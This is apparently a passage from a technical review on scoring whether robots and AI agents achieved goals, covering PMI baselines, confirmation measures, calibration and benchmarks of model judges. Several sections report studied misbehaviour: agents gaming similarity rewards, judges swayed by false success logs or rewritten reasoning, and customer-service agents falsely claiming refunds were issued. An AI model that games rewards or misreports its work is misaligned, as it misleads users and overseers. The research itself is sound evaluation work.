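In *MASS*, Chung, Lim and colleagues (2025) calculate the PMI of each token in a caption, using a black image as the baseline, and average the results. They tested this with the model OFA on 723 grey photographs of 20 kinds of fruit and vegetables, comparing captions such as "This tomato is gray" and "This tomato is red". Without the correction, the caption naming the natural colour scored higher on average for a third of the kinds, compared with only one kind after the correction.

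The prior was misleading here because someone had removed the colour from the photographs. If the picture were just a blurry one of an ordinary kitchen, a judge would be right to use the prior and expect red tomatoes.

The correction also helped with counting, most of all when the model's preference for small numbers was misleading. Accuracy rose from 66.8% to 76.7% when the true numbers were large and the false ones small, and from 65.4% to 70.0% when the numbers were balanced. Some of the improvement probably has another cause. When the task was to find the right image for a caption, the share of correct first choices rose from 38.0% to 55.6%. Removing the prior can't explain this, because a caption has the same prior whichever image it is compared with, and subtracting a constant does not change a ranking. According to the formulas, the uncorrected score averages probabilities and MASS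 averages logarithms, which may account for the difference. When Lin and colleagues had a newer model choose images for Winoground captions, the raw score and PMI both got 37.0%, as expected.

### Which baseline is the prior?

The prior P(t) has to be estimated, because a model doesn't directly output the probability it would assign to t without the record. In principle, P(t) is the average of P(t | i) over all the images the model might have received. Lin and colleagues estimated it by averaging over thousands of training images, then found that one to three images of random noise worked just as well. Chung and colleagues also considered averaging over random images but chose a single black image instead. These shortcuts were good enough for choosing between captions, because an error that affects every caption equally doesn't change which one is chosen. An engineer judging whether one goal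 was achieved needs an accurate estimate of P(t) itself.

What the baseline includes also matters. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.90 after watching a film of a robot peeling an apple. The table shows the resulting odds of 9 to 1 divided by the odds from three invented baselines.

| Baseline | Probability of "yes" | Likelihood ratio | What the ratio measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank film | 0.50 | 9 | What the film adds to the wording of the goal |
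| First frame, with the apple half-peeled | 0.60 | 6 | What the rest of the film adds to the starting position |
| Average over this robot's earlier films | 0.10 | 81 | What this film adds to the robot's track record |

The first frame is the natural baseline for measuring what the robot accomplished. If the apple was already peeled when filming began, the ratio will be close to 1 even though the goal is satisfied. The average is better for comparing this film with what the robot's films usually show. It is also the only one of the three baselines guaranteed to meet the condition that a prior equals the average posterior, provided the earlier films are typical of the attempts the engineer is judging.

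An engineer who takes out one prior and puts in another can count the same evidence twice. Suppose the model reached 0.90 after allowing for this robot usually failing, but its response to the blank film did not take this into account. Dividing the model's odds of 9 to 1 by the blank-film odds of 1 and multiplying by the track-record odds of 1 to 9 gives a posterior of 0.50, even though the 0.90 already allowed for the robot's poor record.

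### Evidence the judge already had

The problem of old evidence, mentioned under the third view, also arises when scientists knew a fact before they had the theory it supports. The standard example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is a slight shift in Mercury's orbit over time that Newtonian physics could not explain. Einstein's general relativity gave the right figure for the shift, which was impressive early support for the theory. But the shift was already well known, and if its probability was 1, no incremental measure would count it as support.

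A baseline prompt can cause the same problem. Suppose line 40 of an agent's log is a report that all the tests passed, and line 90 repeats it. If the baseline includes the first 80 lines, line 90 will seem worthless, even though it would have been strong evidence by itself. The posterior is unaffected because it depends on the whole log, not on which line came first.

One response is to ask how probable the theory would have been if scientists had not known the evidence. This is hard to answer for a physicist, whose other opinions may depend on what astronomers had observed. It is easier for a model, because an engineer can delete the record from the prompt, but this does not remove what the model learnt in training. If the training data included the film or a description of how the attempt ended, the baseline may already reflect the outcome, and the film will appear to add very little.

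### One measure or several

In 1999 Fitelson showed that seven well-known arguments in confirmation theory work with some incremental measures and fail with others, which he called the problem of measure sensitivity. Philosophers could keep all seven arguments by adopting the difference measure. *The Problem of Measure Sensitivity Redux* (Brössel, 2013) showed that this solution fails for a wider set of arguments. None of the nine measures Brössel compared met all six requirements. The table gives the results for the four measures discussed earlier, with two similar requirements combined in the first row.

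| Requirement | Difference | PMI | Log likelihood ratio | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding an irrelevant claim reduces positive support | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Adding an irrelevant claim weakens negative support | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| For one hypothesis, a higher posterior means more support | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Proof gives the most support possible | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| If posteriors are nearly equal, the less expected hypothesis gets more support | Yes | Yes | No | No |

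The first row matters for goals with several parts. Suppose a film raises the probability that a robot shelved a cup from 0.50 to 0.99. The robot also had to switch off a heater in another room, which it does half the time, but the film does not show that room. The probability that it did both rises from 0.25 to 0.495. PMI is 0.68 for the cup alone and for both jobs together, so adding the unseen heater does not lower the robot's score. The likelihood ratio falls from 99 for the cup alone to 2.9 for both jobs.

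The requirements in the last two rows contradict each other, so no measure can meet all six. Suppose a log proves that a robot drew the seven of spades. The robot has then certainly achieved both the goal "draw a black card" and the goal "draw the seven of spades". If proof gives the most support possible, the two goals must get the same score, but if the less expected goal must get more support, "draw the seven of spades" must score higher. The last requirement comes from Huber, who wanted a measure that leads scientists to informative truths, and an unexpected hypothesis is informative because it rules out more. That is a good reason for a scientist to prefer the seven of spades, but the robot achieved both goals equally.

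Brössel says philosophers can either keep looking for one correct measure and give up at least one of the arguments, or accept that there are several kinds of support. He finds the second option attractive and quotes Carnap's observation that scientists have often argued over rival definitions without noticing that they were defining different things. But he says pluralists must show that more than one measure is needed and explain which measures to exclude.

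Steel defends a restricted pluralism that partly meets this demand. He thinks the best measure can depend on the hypotheses being compared. PMI's trouble with irrelevant additions can't arise if the hypotheses are rival values of a single quantity, such as which of three shelves the cup is on. It can arise if one hypothesis is "the cup is on the shelf" and the other adds a claim about the heater.

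His restriction comes from decision theory. Two records must support a hypothesis equally if learning one instead of the other could never change a decision that depends on whether the hypothesis is true. The expected losses depend on the record only through the posterior, so records that give a hypothesis the same posterior must get the same score. This rules out a measure that Carnap considered, P(G and E) − P(G) × P(E). Suppose two films each raise the probability of success from 0.50 to 0.90, but the first film has a probability of 0.10 and the second has a probability of 0.001. Carnap's measure gives the first film 0.04 and the second 0.0004, although an engineer should make the same decision after either. PMI, the difference measure, the likelihood ratio and Z all satisfy the restriction.

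## Satisfied goals or shared words: what the readouts respond to

A video can raise the probability of a goal statement just by showing the things the statement mentions. Chen and colleagues suspect that this is why TOPReward worked less well when they scored the instruction's own words, though they don't report by how much. In their example, a visible apple makes "apple" probable whether or not the robot has peeled it.

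This is only a hypothesis, and the prompt Chen and colleagues used allows another explanation. It introduces the instruction as a task that the robot completes, so the model only has to predict which task a robot in that scene was given. A failed attempt to peel an apple still looks like an attempt to peel one, so even "peel" could get a high probability. To test which explanation is right, an engineer could score the instruction token by token after films of peeled and unpeeled apples. If Chen and colleagues are right, "apple" should be about equally probable after both, and "peel" should be more probable after the films of peeled apples. They don't report such a test.

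A related experiment supports part of their explanation. In *Do Pre-trained Vision-Language Models Encode Object States?*, Newman, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked models to pick the right description from ten for each of 25,735 frames from instructional videos. In the harder version, the wrong descriptions included the same object in other states, such as "an apple that is cut" for a picture of a whole apple. CLIP, the model behind CLIPScore, chose a description with the right object 92.5% of the time but the right state only 40.8%. PaliGemma, which answers in text, got the state right 71.6% of the time in the easier version and 24.2% in the harder one. These models recognised objects much better than their states. But the experiment used similarity scores and multiple-choice answers, not the probability of a description's words.

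### Why PMI does not solve the problem

In an invented example, a model gives "the robot peeled the apple" a log-probability of −6 after a film that ends with a peeled apple, −7 after one that ends with an unpeeled apple, and −14 after a baseline film with no apple.

| Film | Log-probability | PMI |
|---|---|---|
| Peeled apple | −6 | 8 |
| Unpeeled apple | −7 | 7 |
| No apple (baseline) | −14 | 0 |

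The film of the failure gets a PMI of 7, which means that it made the statement about 1,100 times as probable as the baseline did. The score for the successful film has two parts:

8 = [−6 − (−7)] + [−7 − (−14)] = 1 + 7

Only 1 of the 8 comes from the peeling, and the other 7 come from showing an apple at all. PMI can correct for competition between wordings, because that competition affects the statement with or without the film. It can't remove the effect of the visible apple, because the apple is in the film but not in the baseline.

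PMI also leaves the gap between the two films' scores unchanged. An engineer could set a threshold of 7.5, but it would be fragile. If a closer camera made the apple more prominent and added 2 to the score, an unpeeled apple filmed from nearby would score 9, higher than the peeled apple filmed from further away.

### Removing what the films share

One remedy is to use a baseline with the same objects. If the baseline film shows the same robot and unpeeled apple, its log-probability might be −7, so the successful film scores 1 and the failed one 0. The first frame of the attempt can serve as this baseline, but only if the objects are already visible. If the robot takes the apple out of a drawer halfway through, the first frame contains no apple and the original problem returns.

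Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Zero*, build a first-frame comparison into a reward based on CLIP:

score = 0.7 × similarity(current image, goal) − 0.3 × similarity(current image, first image)

The second term penalises the robot while the scene still looks as it did at the start. On six short simulated episodes, the score rose at 13 of 18 steps towards the goal, compared with 12 for the best methods that first had a model describe the image in words. This difference is tiny, and the paper doesn't report results without the penalty. Any visible change would also reduce the penalty, including knocking the apple off the table.

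When Zhang and colleagues phrased the goal as a command, such as opening a drawer by its handle, the captioning models repeated the goal's language in their descriptions even before the robot had made any progress. So they phrased their goals as end states, such as "The cabinet drawer is fully open".

The other remedy is a contrast statement, which mentions the same things but is true if the robot failed, such as "the robot left the peel on the apple". Suppose its log-probability is −8 after the successful film, −6.5 after the failed one and −14.5 after the baseline with no apple.

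| Film | "Peeled the apple" | "Left the peel on the apple" | Difference | Difference minus baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peeled apple | −6 | −8 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Unpeeled apple | −7 | −6.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| No apple (baseline) | −14 | −14.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

If the visible apple adds the same amount to both log-probabilities, subtracting one from the other cancels it. The last column also removes any general preference for one sentence over the other. The failed film now has a negative score, although its PMI for the original statement was almost as high as the successful film's.

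The apple may not raise the probability of both statements equally, so the engineer should keep them as similar as possible. A description of what a failed attempt would show is usually better than "The robot did not peel the apple", because people seldom write down what a robot did not do.

### Comparing two pictures of the same object

*STATUS Bench* (Ukai, Kurita and Inoue, 2025) provides some evidence that comparing similar records helps. The researchers collected 404 pairs of images that differ mainly in the state of an object, such as an open and a closed cabinet, and asked models to choose between two descriptions for each image. GPT-4o chose correctly for 64.1% of images but got both images in a pair right only 32.7% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. In 92.67% of the errors the researchers examined, the model gave the same answer for both images in a pair.

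They then compared the probability of answer "A" across the two images, and assigned "A" to the image where it was higher and "B" to the other. This got both images right in 73.76% of pairs. Guessing would now score 50%, because the method always gives the two images different answers. The result is still above chance, so the probabilities contained information about the object's state that the models' separate answers had hidden. A preference for one letter may have hidden it, as well as the effect of the object. An engineer could compare an attempt with a video of a known failure in the same way.

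Winoground's captions use the same words in different orders, so they can be used to compare three readouts. Lin and colleagues tested all three with LLaVA-1.5. They tested the string probability and PMI in their study of language priors, and the probability of "Yes" in their VQAScore paper. EqBen is a similar test. The numbers are percentages, and a method gets credit only if it chooses correctly twice.

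| Readout | Winoground, choose the caption | Winoground, choose the image | EqBen, choose the caption | EqBen, choose the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| String probability (length-averaged) | 36.3 | 37.0 | 25.7 | 42.1 |
| PMI | 44.3 | 37.0 | 42.9 | 42.1 |
| Probability of "Yes" | 45.5 | 41.3 | 42.9 | 60.0 |

When the model had to choose a caption, PMI did about as well as asking a question. Choosing an image is closer to the apple case, because the statement stays the same while the record changes. PMI made no difference there, but asking a question helped slightly on Winoground and a lot on EqBen. Asking a question therefore seems to do more than correct for familiar wording. *DEPICT* (2026) still uses VQAScore's question for one part of its score, alongside separate questions about details.

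### Giving TOPReward the wrong instruction

The average log-probability of "True" fell from −1.68 to −5.04 when Chen and colleagues paired successful videos with instructions from other tasks. In a second test, they scored the videos of 20 tasks against all 20 instructions. They turned the scores into a grid of positive weights, then rescaled it until each row and column summed to one. This removes any general advantage that an instruction has with every video. The average weight on the correct pairings, which would be 0.05 by chance, was 0.420 for TOPReward with Qwen3-VL-8B, 0.376 for TOPReward with the larger Qwen3-VL-32B, and 0.149 for Robometer, the trained reward model.

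TOPReward clearly responds to the instruction. The size of its lead over Robometer is harder to interpret, because it depends on how the researchers turned each method's scores into weights. Squaring every weight, for example, would usually increase the total on the correct pairings without changing which instruction scores highest for each video.

These tests are easier than recognising a failed attempt. A program that only checked whether the objects in the instruction appear in the video would do well on many wrong instructions. For example, it would reject "put the pen in the cup" for a video of a towel. But it would accept every failed attempt to fold the towel. Some tasks in the benchmark share objects, particularly cubes, but the averages don't show how TOPReward did on those alone.

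The 129 real failures in TOPReward's success-detection test are better evidence, and TOPReward did well on them. But the score used in that test compared "True" with "False" and "Yes" with "No", so the result doesn't show that the probability of "True" alone would do as well. TOPReward did much worse on the closely matched successes and failures that Memmel and colleagues collected.

### Rewards for similar words

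The dependence on shared content is especially obvious in rewards based on similarity. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studied models that reward an agent when its behaviour resembles its instruction, using the same kind of similarity as CLIPScore. In the paper's example, such a model may represent "take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" as similar because they share most of their words, even though their results are very different.

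To test this, Huang and colleagues altered matching pairs of behaviour and instruction so that they no longer matched. They negated the instruction or reversed the behaviour. They also joined two tasks, then swapped their order or deleted one of them in either the instruction or the behaviour, but not both. The altered pairs still got high similarity scores, so an agent could earn a reward for doing only the first half of a job, or for doing the steps in the wrong order.

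They also trained agents in three difficult games: Montezuma's Revenge, a navigation task in Minigrid, and Crafter, a two-dimensional game like Minecraft. One reward, DEIR, encourages exploration by rewarding the agent for finding new situations, and does not depend on the instructions. Pixl2R is one of the two similarity rewards they tested.

| Reward added to the game's own | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter |
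|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Exploration (DEIR) | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Similarity (Pixl2R) | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.40 |
| Similarity with a threshold | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
| Similarity with the full correction (BiMI) | 0.162 | 37.5 | 7.95 |
| BiMI and exploration | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

The similarity reward did worse than exploration in every game, and worse than adding no reward. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents received rewards for falling off cliffs.

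Huang and colleagues' correction, BiMI, rewards the agent only when the similarity passes a threshold, which they set using correctly matched pairs. The reward is 1 minus the share of time steps at which the same instruction passed the threshold in the previous round of training. It is 0.6 for an instruction that passed 40% of the time and 0.95 for one that passed 5% of the time. They derive this from mutual information, the average of PMI, but the final formula subtracts a frequency instead of dividing by it, so it is closer to the difference measure.

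The second part lowered the score in Crafter but improved it in the other two games. Even with exploration added, BiMI scored 11.0 in Crafter, compared with 19.7 for exploration alone. Like PMI in the apple example, this part subtracts the same amount from correct and incorrect rewards for an instruction. It can make the agent rely less on an instruction that is too easy to satisfy, but it doesn't identify which rewards were mistakes.

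Asking the model a question may work better for negation. On the Winoground items that involve negation, Lin and colleagues report that CLIPScore got none right, while VQAScore got 40% right with LLaVA-1.5 and 60% with their own model. All the scores they report for these items are multiples of 20, which suggests there were very few items.

### Near misses

Later tests make the wrong answers more like the right ones. *I-FailSense* (2025) pairs successful demonstrations with other instructions from the same category, so a video of a robot lifting a red block might come with an instruction to lift something else. A model then can't detect the mismatch by recognising the action alone, though recognising the object may be enough.

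*RoboReward* (2026) also cuts successful videos short to create near misses, so that the outcome changes but the robot, objects and instruction stay the same. Two models trained with such examples came first and fourth of 22 on a benchmark from the same project. The benchmark results also showed that general-purpose models were not yet reliable in every robotic setting. But a shortened success may stop in the middle of a movement, whereas a robot that has really failed may finish its movements and look as if it has succeeded.

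*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 detectors against the recorded outcomes of 2,197 attempts from 14 sources. The best had an average balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing would score 0.5. Detectors did very well when an object's movement showed whether the robot had succeeded. They were close to chance when success depended on whether two parts had made contact, and none scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks of this kind. A plug just outside its socket looks almost the same as one that is fully in. Models trained specifically to detect failures usually did worse than general-purpose ones, so the advantage of specialised training in RoboReward may not carry over to other data.

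Judges often resolve unclear cases in the robot's favour. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of AI agents in the physical world, reports that the judge in the robot benchmark RoboTwin 2.0 accepted 61 of 101 failed attempts. Navasardyan and colleagues also describe a bias towards success when the evidence is ambiguous, although according to the survey they based this on an informal reading of one model's reasoning.

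The bias is not universal. On 100 clips, half failures and half successes, the judge in *OSCAR* (2026) correctly rejected 90% of the failures but recognised only 66% of the successes. Its prompt asks for a yes/no verdict, a partial-progress score and a short reason. The progress score may have helped by letting the judge record near-successes, but *OSCAR* did not test this.

A judge can detect some failures only by connecting events across a whole film. *Benchmarking Visual State Tracking in Multimodal Video Understanding* (2026) tests models on 1,500 questions that cannot be answered from a single frame or short segment. Leading models did far worse than people and only modestly better than a method that relies on which answers are common. A judge that tracks events this poorly has little evidence to use except which objects appear and how such films usually end.

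### When the record mentions success

An agent's log can repeat the goal's wording whether or not the goal was achieved. In *Execution Logs Sway VLM Judges of Robot Progress* (2026), a robot has to pass a pen from its left arm to its right and put it on a plate, but the right arm never takes the pen. A Qwen model that saw only the images correctly answered that the robot was losing progress. When the model also received a log entry falsely recording that the robot had finished, it answered that the robot was making progress and cited the log.

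When given supportive logs, the Qwen judges accepted most near misses, while the GPT and Claude judges barely changed their answers on single clips. The images contradicted the logs here, though trusting a log is reasonable when the images are unclear.

The paper also describes an experiment in which Khalifa and colleagues rewrote a web agent's reasoning but left its actions and observations unchanged. When the new reasoning described progress that hadn't happened, judges accepted more failed attempts as successes. Changes to the prompt reduced this effect, but the judges then missed more real successes.

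Rewording the instruction can also change the verdict. *When the World Is the Test Suite* reports a test in which GPT-5.1 rated progress on a scale from 1 to 5. For 15.3% of 613 attempts, it gave 1 or 2 under one wording and 4 or 5 under another. When the rewording switched between describing the action and describing the goal, this happened for 30.0% of 834 attempts. Reward models built for robots were much more stable.

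### A test with four kinds of record

To separate success from shared words, an engineer can vary them independently. The goal statement stays the same, and only the record changes. Here is an example with agent logs and the goal "peel the apple":

| | Goal achieved | Goal not achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Shares the goal's words | "I used the peeler to peel the apple, and all the skin came off." | "I tried to peel the apple, but the peeler broke before it cut the skin." |
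| Uses other words | "I removed all the skin from the Granny Smith with a knife." | "I switched on the lamp." |

The effect of success is the average difference between the two columns, and the effect of shared words is the average difference between the two rows. The scores below are invented, and the PMI baseline is again −14.

| Readout | Success, shared words | Failure, shared words | Success, other words | Failure, other words | Effect of success | Effect of shared words |
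|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log string probability | −6 | −7 | −11 | −14 | 2 | 6 |
| PMI | 8 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Log-odds of "yes" | 3 | −1 | 2 | −5 | 5.5 | 2.5 |

The usual test with an unrelated task compares a success that shares the goal's words with a failure that doesn't. All three readouts look equally good on that test, with a difference of 8. This difference is always the sum of the effect of success and the effect of shared words, so we can't tell from it how much of the score comes from success. Chen and colleagues' difference of 3.36 between right and wrong instructions has the same limitation, although they changed the instruction instead of the record.

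The most informative comparison is between a success described in different words from the goal and a failure whose description shares the goal's words. In this example, the string probability and PMI are both higher for the failure, while the log-odds of "yes" are higher for the success.

Different readouts use different scales, so the engineer should count how often each one ranks this pair correctly. With 100 independent goals, guessing would get about 50 right, with a standard error of 5. The logs should be similar in length and detail, and people should agree that each one has enough information to tell whether the robot succeeded. The failures should be ones the robot is likely to produce.

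For films, the engineer can vary whether the camera shows the objects named in the goal. A film of a success might leave out the apple and show only a complete strip of fresh peel in a bin that was empty at the start, while a film of a failure might show the robot running a peeler over the apple without cutting the skin.

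## Do the numbers match how often goals are achieved?

An engineer can test a readout in two ways on films or logs whose outcomes are known. Ranking is whether successes score higher than failures, which ROC-AUC measures. Calibration is whether scores match how often the robot succeeds, for example whether it succeeded in 90% of the cases that score 0.9. If a robot succeeds 48% of the time, a judge that gives every film 0.48 is perfectly calibrated but can't tell a success from a failure. Dividing a good judge's readouts by ten wouldn't change its ranking but would ruin its calibration.

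To measure calibration, the engineer sorts the cases into bins by readout and compares each bin's average readout with its success rate. Here are invented results for 100 films.

| Readout | Films | Average readout | Share that succeeded | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 10 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 20 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 50 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.25 |

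The usual summary, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends for judges, is the expected calibration error. It averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the cases:

0.20 × 0 + 0.10 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.25 + 0.50 × 0.25 = 0.185

This judge is overconfident by 18.5 percentage points on average, but it ranks films reasonably well, since the success rate rises from each bin to the next.

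A useless judge can also have a low calibration error. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested judges on 400 recorded runs of a customer-support agent, 100 of them correct and 300 with one deliberately inserted fault. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model called 99% of the faulty runs faulty, but also 100% of the correct ones. Its calibration error was 0.148, lower than the 0.253 of a Qwen model that could at least detect some faults. Because three-quarters of the runs were faulty, a judge that called nearly everything faulty was right about three-quarters of the time. If only 5% had been faulty, it would have been right about 5% of the time, and its confidence would have been far too high.

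### Only a posterior can be compared with a success rate

A PMI of 0.68 or a likelihood ratio of 99 predicts a particular success rate only after the engineer combines it with a prior to get a posterior. With PMI, a wrong prior can produce a probability above 1. For example, a PMI of 0.68 and a prior of 0.90 would give 0.90 × exp(0.68) ≈ 1.78.

The engineer can test the likelihood ratio separately, using examples of both successes and failures. If 2% of failures get a ratio of about 9, then about 18% of successes should too. This test doesn't require knowing how often the robot succeeds.

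A posterior loses its calibration when the robot's success rate changes, because it has the old prior built in. If successes and failures still look the same, it will rank attempts as well as before.

### Using the whole score distribution

Many judges give a score, such as 1 to 9, instead of a yes or no. The usual method is to take the most probable score, or mode. Another is to take the mean, weighting each score by the probability of its token. Suppose a judge gives one answer a 50% probability of scoring 7, 40% of scoring 8 and 10% of scoring 9, and another answer 50% for 7, 40% for 6 and 10% for 5. Both modes are 7, but the means are 7.6 and 6.4.

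*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the mean with the mode for four judges, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B. The task was to identify which of two replies people preferred. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. On RewardBench, one of the benchmarks, when the judges scored replies separately and without reasoning, using the mean instead of the mode raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0% and Llama's from 72.2% to 79.3%. Much of the gain came from breaking ties. Llama's modes tied on 35% of pairs, and the mean chose correctly on 69% of those.

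The mean also reduced the squared error from 0.118 to 0.102 for GPT-4o and from 0.192 to 0.155 for Llama. Squared error penalises miscalibration as well as poor ranking. If the only scores are 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the mean is the renormalised probability of "yes", so the second view's readout is the simplest version of this method.

Asking the judge to reason before giving its score narrowed the distribution. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores was 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 with it. Once a model has argued for a high score, it is likely to give one, even if it could just as easily have argued for a low one. The mean was more accurate without reasoning in 30 of 40 comparisons that used scores, but reasoning helped the smaller models when they had to name the better reply directly. An engineer who wants both the reasoning and a measure of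 uncertainty could have the judge reason several times and average the results.

### Stated confidence or token probabilities?

An engineer can also ask the model to write down a probability. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) compares this with token probabilities on 490 pairs of chatbot replies. In one version, the model stated the probability that reply A was better than reply B. In the other, it had to answer "A" or "B", and Landesberg read the probabilities of the two tokens. The table compares both with how often A was better according to the reference labels.

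| Range | Stated, average | A was better | Token, average | A was better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.31 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.61 |

The average gap was 0.12 for stated probabilities and 0.27 for token probabilities. These averages give every bin equal weight. Most of the token probabilities were in the top and bottom bins, where the gaps were 0.37 and 0.29, so weighting bins by their number of pairs would probably raise the average gap for token probabilities.

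Earlier advice favoured token probabilities because models' written scores were overconfident and clustered on round numbers. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) argues that this advice no longer holds for the leading proprietary models. The paper labels older models "pre-2025" and newer ones "post-2025", but the labels are loose. The older group includes GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, and the newer group includes GPT-5.2, from December 2025.

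Hsiao's basic prompt asks for "True" or "False" and a confidence from 0 to 100, and describes what each range means. The improved prompt adds a warning that begins "You have been consistently overconfident in past evaluations". It also tells the model to argue for "True", then for "False", and then decide. Hsiao tested both prompts on 2,700 examples in which a model judged whether a source supported a claim. The table gives percentages for some of the ten models.

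| Model | Calibration error, basic | Calibration error, improved | Balanced accuracy, basic | Balanced accuracy, improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (older) | 11.2 | 4.4 | 81.7 | 79.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (older) | 17.7 | 13.5 | 80.7 | 78.0 |
| GPT-5.4 (newer) | 12.7 | 9.1 | 81.3 | 81.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (newer) | 9.1 | 3.3 | 80.9 | 82.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (newer) | 13.1 | 11.2 | 83.3 | 83.0 |

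Calibration improved for all ten models, almost entirely because of the warning. Balanced accuracy fell by an average of 1.8 points for the older models and rose by 0.7 for the newer ones.

The comparison with token probabilities was much narrower, using four GPT models that rated summaries. As the questions became more subjective, token probabilities held up better for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, while stated confidence held up better for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Stated confidence also agreed more closely with experts' ratings in each newer GPT model, while token probabilities showed no steady trend. These results measure agreement with human ratings, so they don't establish that stated confidence is better calibrated than token probability on the newer models. Hsiao also excludes tasks with checkable answers, which include many of the goals people give agents.

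Engineers often can't use token probabilities. Gemini 3 doesn't provide them, and according to Hsiao, Claude models never have and recent GPT models provide them only in some configurations.

TOPReward's advantage over written percentages disappeared with Gemini, which also fits the idea that the better method depends on the model. This doesn't count against the second view, that the readout should be the posterior, because that view doesn't depend on how the posterior is obtained from a model. But a comparison of PMI with "the posterior" may be testing a poor way of reading the posterior. An engineer who changes models should repeat the comparison.

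### Good agreement overall, poor choices within one job

Landesberg's main experiment was about choosing the best of several replies to a prompt. For each of 5,000 prompts, GPT-5 scored four replies from 0 to 100. Across all the replies, the correlation between its scores and the reference scores was 0.47, which many people would consider adequate. Among replies to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27.

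Landesberg measured how useful the choices were by calculating recovery, the improvement over a random choice as a share of the improvement a perfect choice would bring. Suppose four replies have true scores of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A random choice scores 0.74 on average and a perfect choice scores 0.90, so a judge whose choices average 0.82 has a recovery of 50%. GPT-5's recovery was 21%.

A judge can get a good overall correlation by recognising which prompts tend to get better replies, whichever model answers, but this doesn't help it choose between replies to the same prompt. Ties were also a problem, as GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and two-thirds of the pairs tied. When it compared two replies directly, recovery rose from 21% to 61% on a set of 7,000 pairs, but this advantage didn't carry over to a stricter test with four replies.

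The same thing can happen with robots. Suppose a judge gives every film of the lamp task 0.90 and every film of the one-strip apple task 0.01, which are the robot's usual success rates. This judge is perfectly calibrated. If there are equally many films of each task, its ROC-AUC is also high, about 0.95, because most successes are lamp films and most failures are apple films. Yet it can't identify the one apple film in a hundred that shows a success. The engineer should therefore calculate the ROC-AUC separately for each task.

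Recalibrating the scores wouldn't help pick the best reply. Landesberg points out that any adjustment that keeps the scores in the same order leaves the same reply in first place. In tests with five judges, such an adjustment raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but left recovery almost unchanged.

### Judges of agents' work

Judges of software agents are often asked directly whether the agent completed its task. *AJ-Bench* (2026), for example, prompts the judge to analyse the agent's actions and then give a verdict of "TRUE" or "FALSE" on whether they completed the instruction.

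LLM judges can be fairly accurate at deciding whether an agent completed its task. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, collected 931 attempts by agents to carry out tasks on a phone, about half of them successful, and had people label the outcomes. Across six judging methods and five models, the judges' accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%. Pairs of human labellers agreed 88.4% of the time before discussing their differences.

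Coding agents are harder to judge. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents attempt 100 difficult programming tasks, then asked a second copy of the same model to inspect each solution and state the probability that it was correct. In another version, they told the second copy to look for bugs first.

| Model | Tasks solved | Average stated probability | Calibration error | ROC-AUC | Calibration error, bug hunt | ROC-AUC, bug hunt |
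|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.64 |

The reviewers were very overconfident and barely better than chance at ranking successes above failures. Reviewers that saw only the task, before any attempt, ranked slightly better than those that saw the solution, though the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution raises the reviewer's confidence. Looking for bugs improved calibration for all three models. But it lowered GPT's confidence in correct and incorrect solutions by almost the same amount, so it did little to help GPT tell them apart.

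Judges also have trouble detecting when an agent wrongly reports success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied customer-service agents that told customers they had issued a refund or changed a booking when the database showed otherwise. Five judges were tested with several prompts, and none distinguished these cases from real successes with a ROC-AUC above 0.65, even when the prompt included the full task specification. The judges gave more credit to confident closing messages whether or not the agent had succeeded.

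A simple classifier based on the words in the closing messages reached about 0.83 on new tasks. Unlike the judges, it had been trained on labelled outcomes. Its score was only about 0.67 when it was trained on airline tasks and tested on retail ones, or the reverse. The judges were all from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. The test was also much harder than the one with phones, because it left out every failure the agent had admitted.

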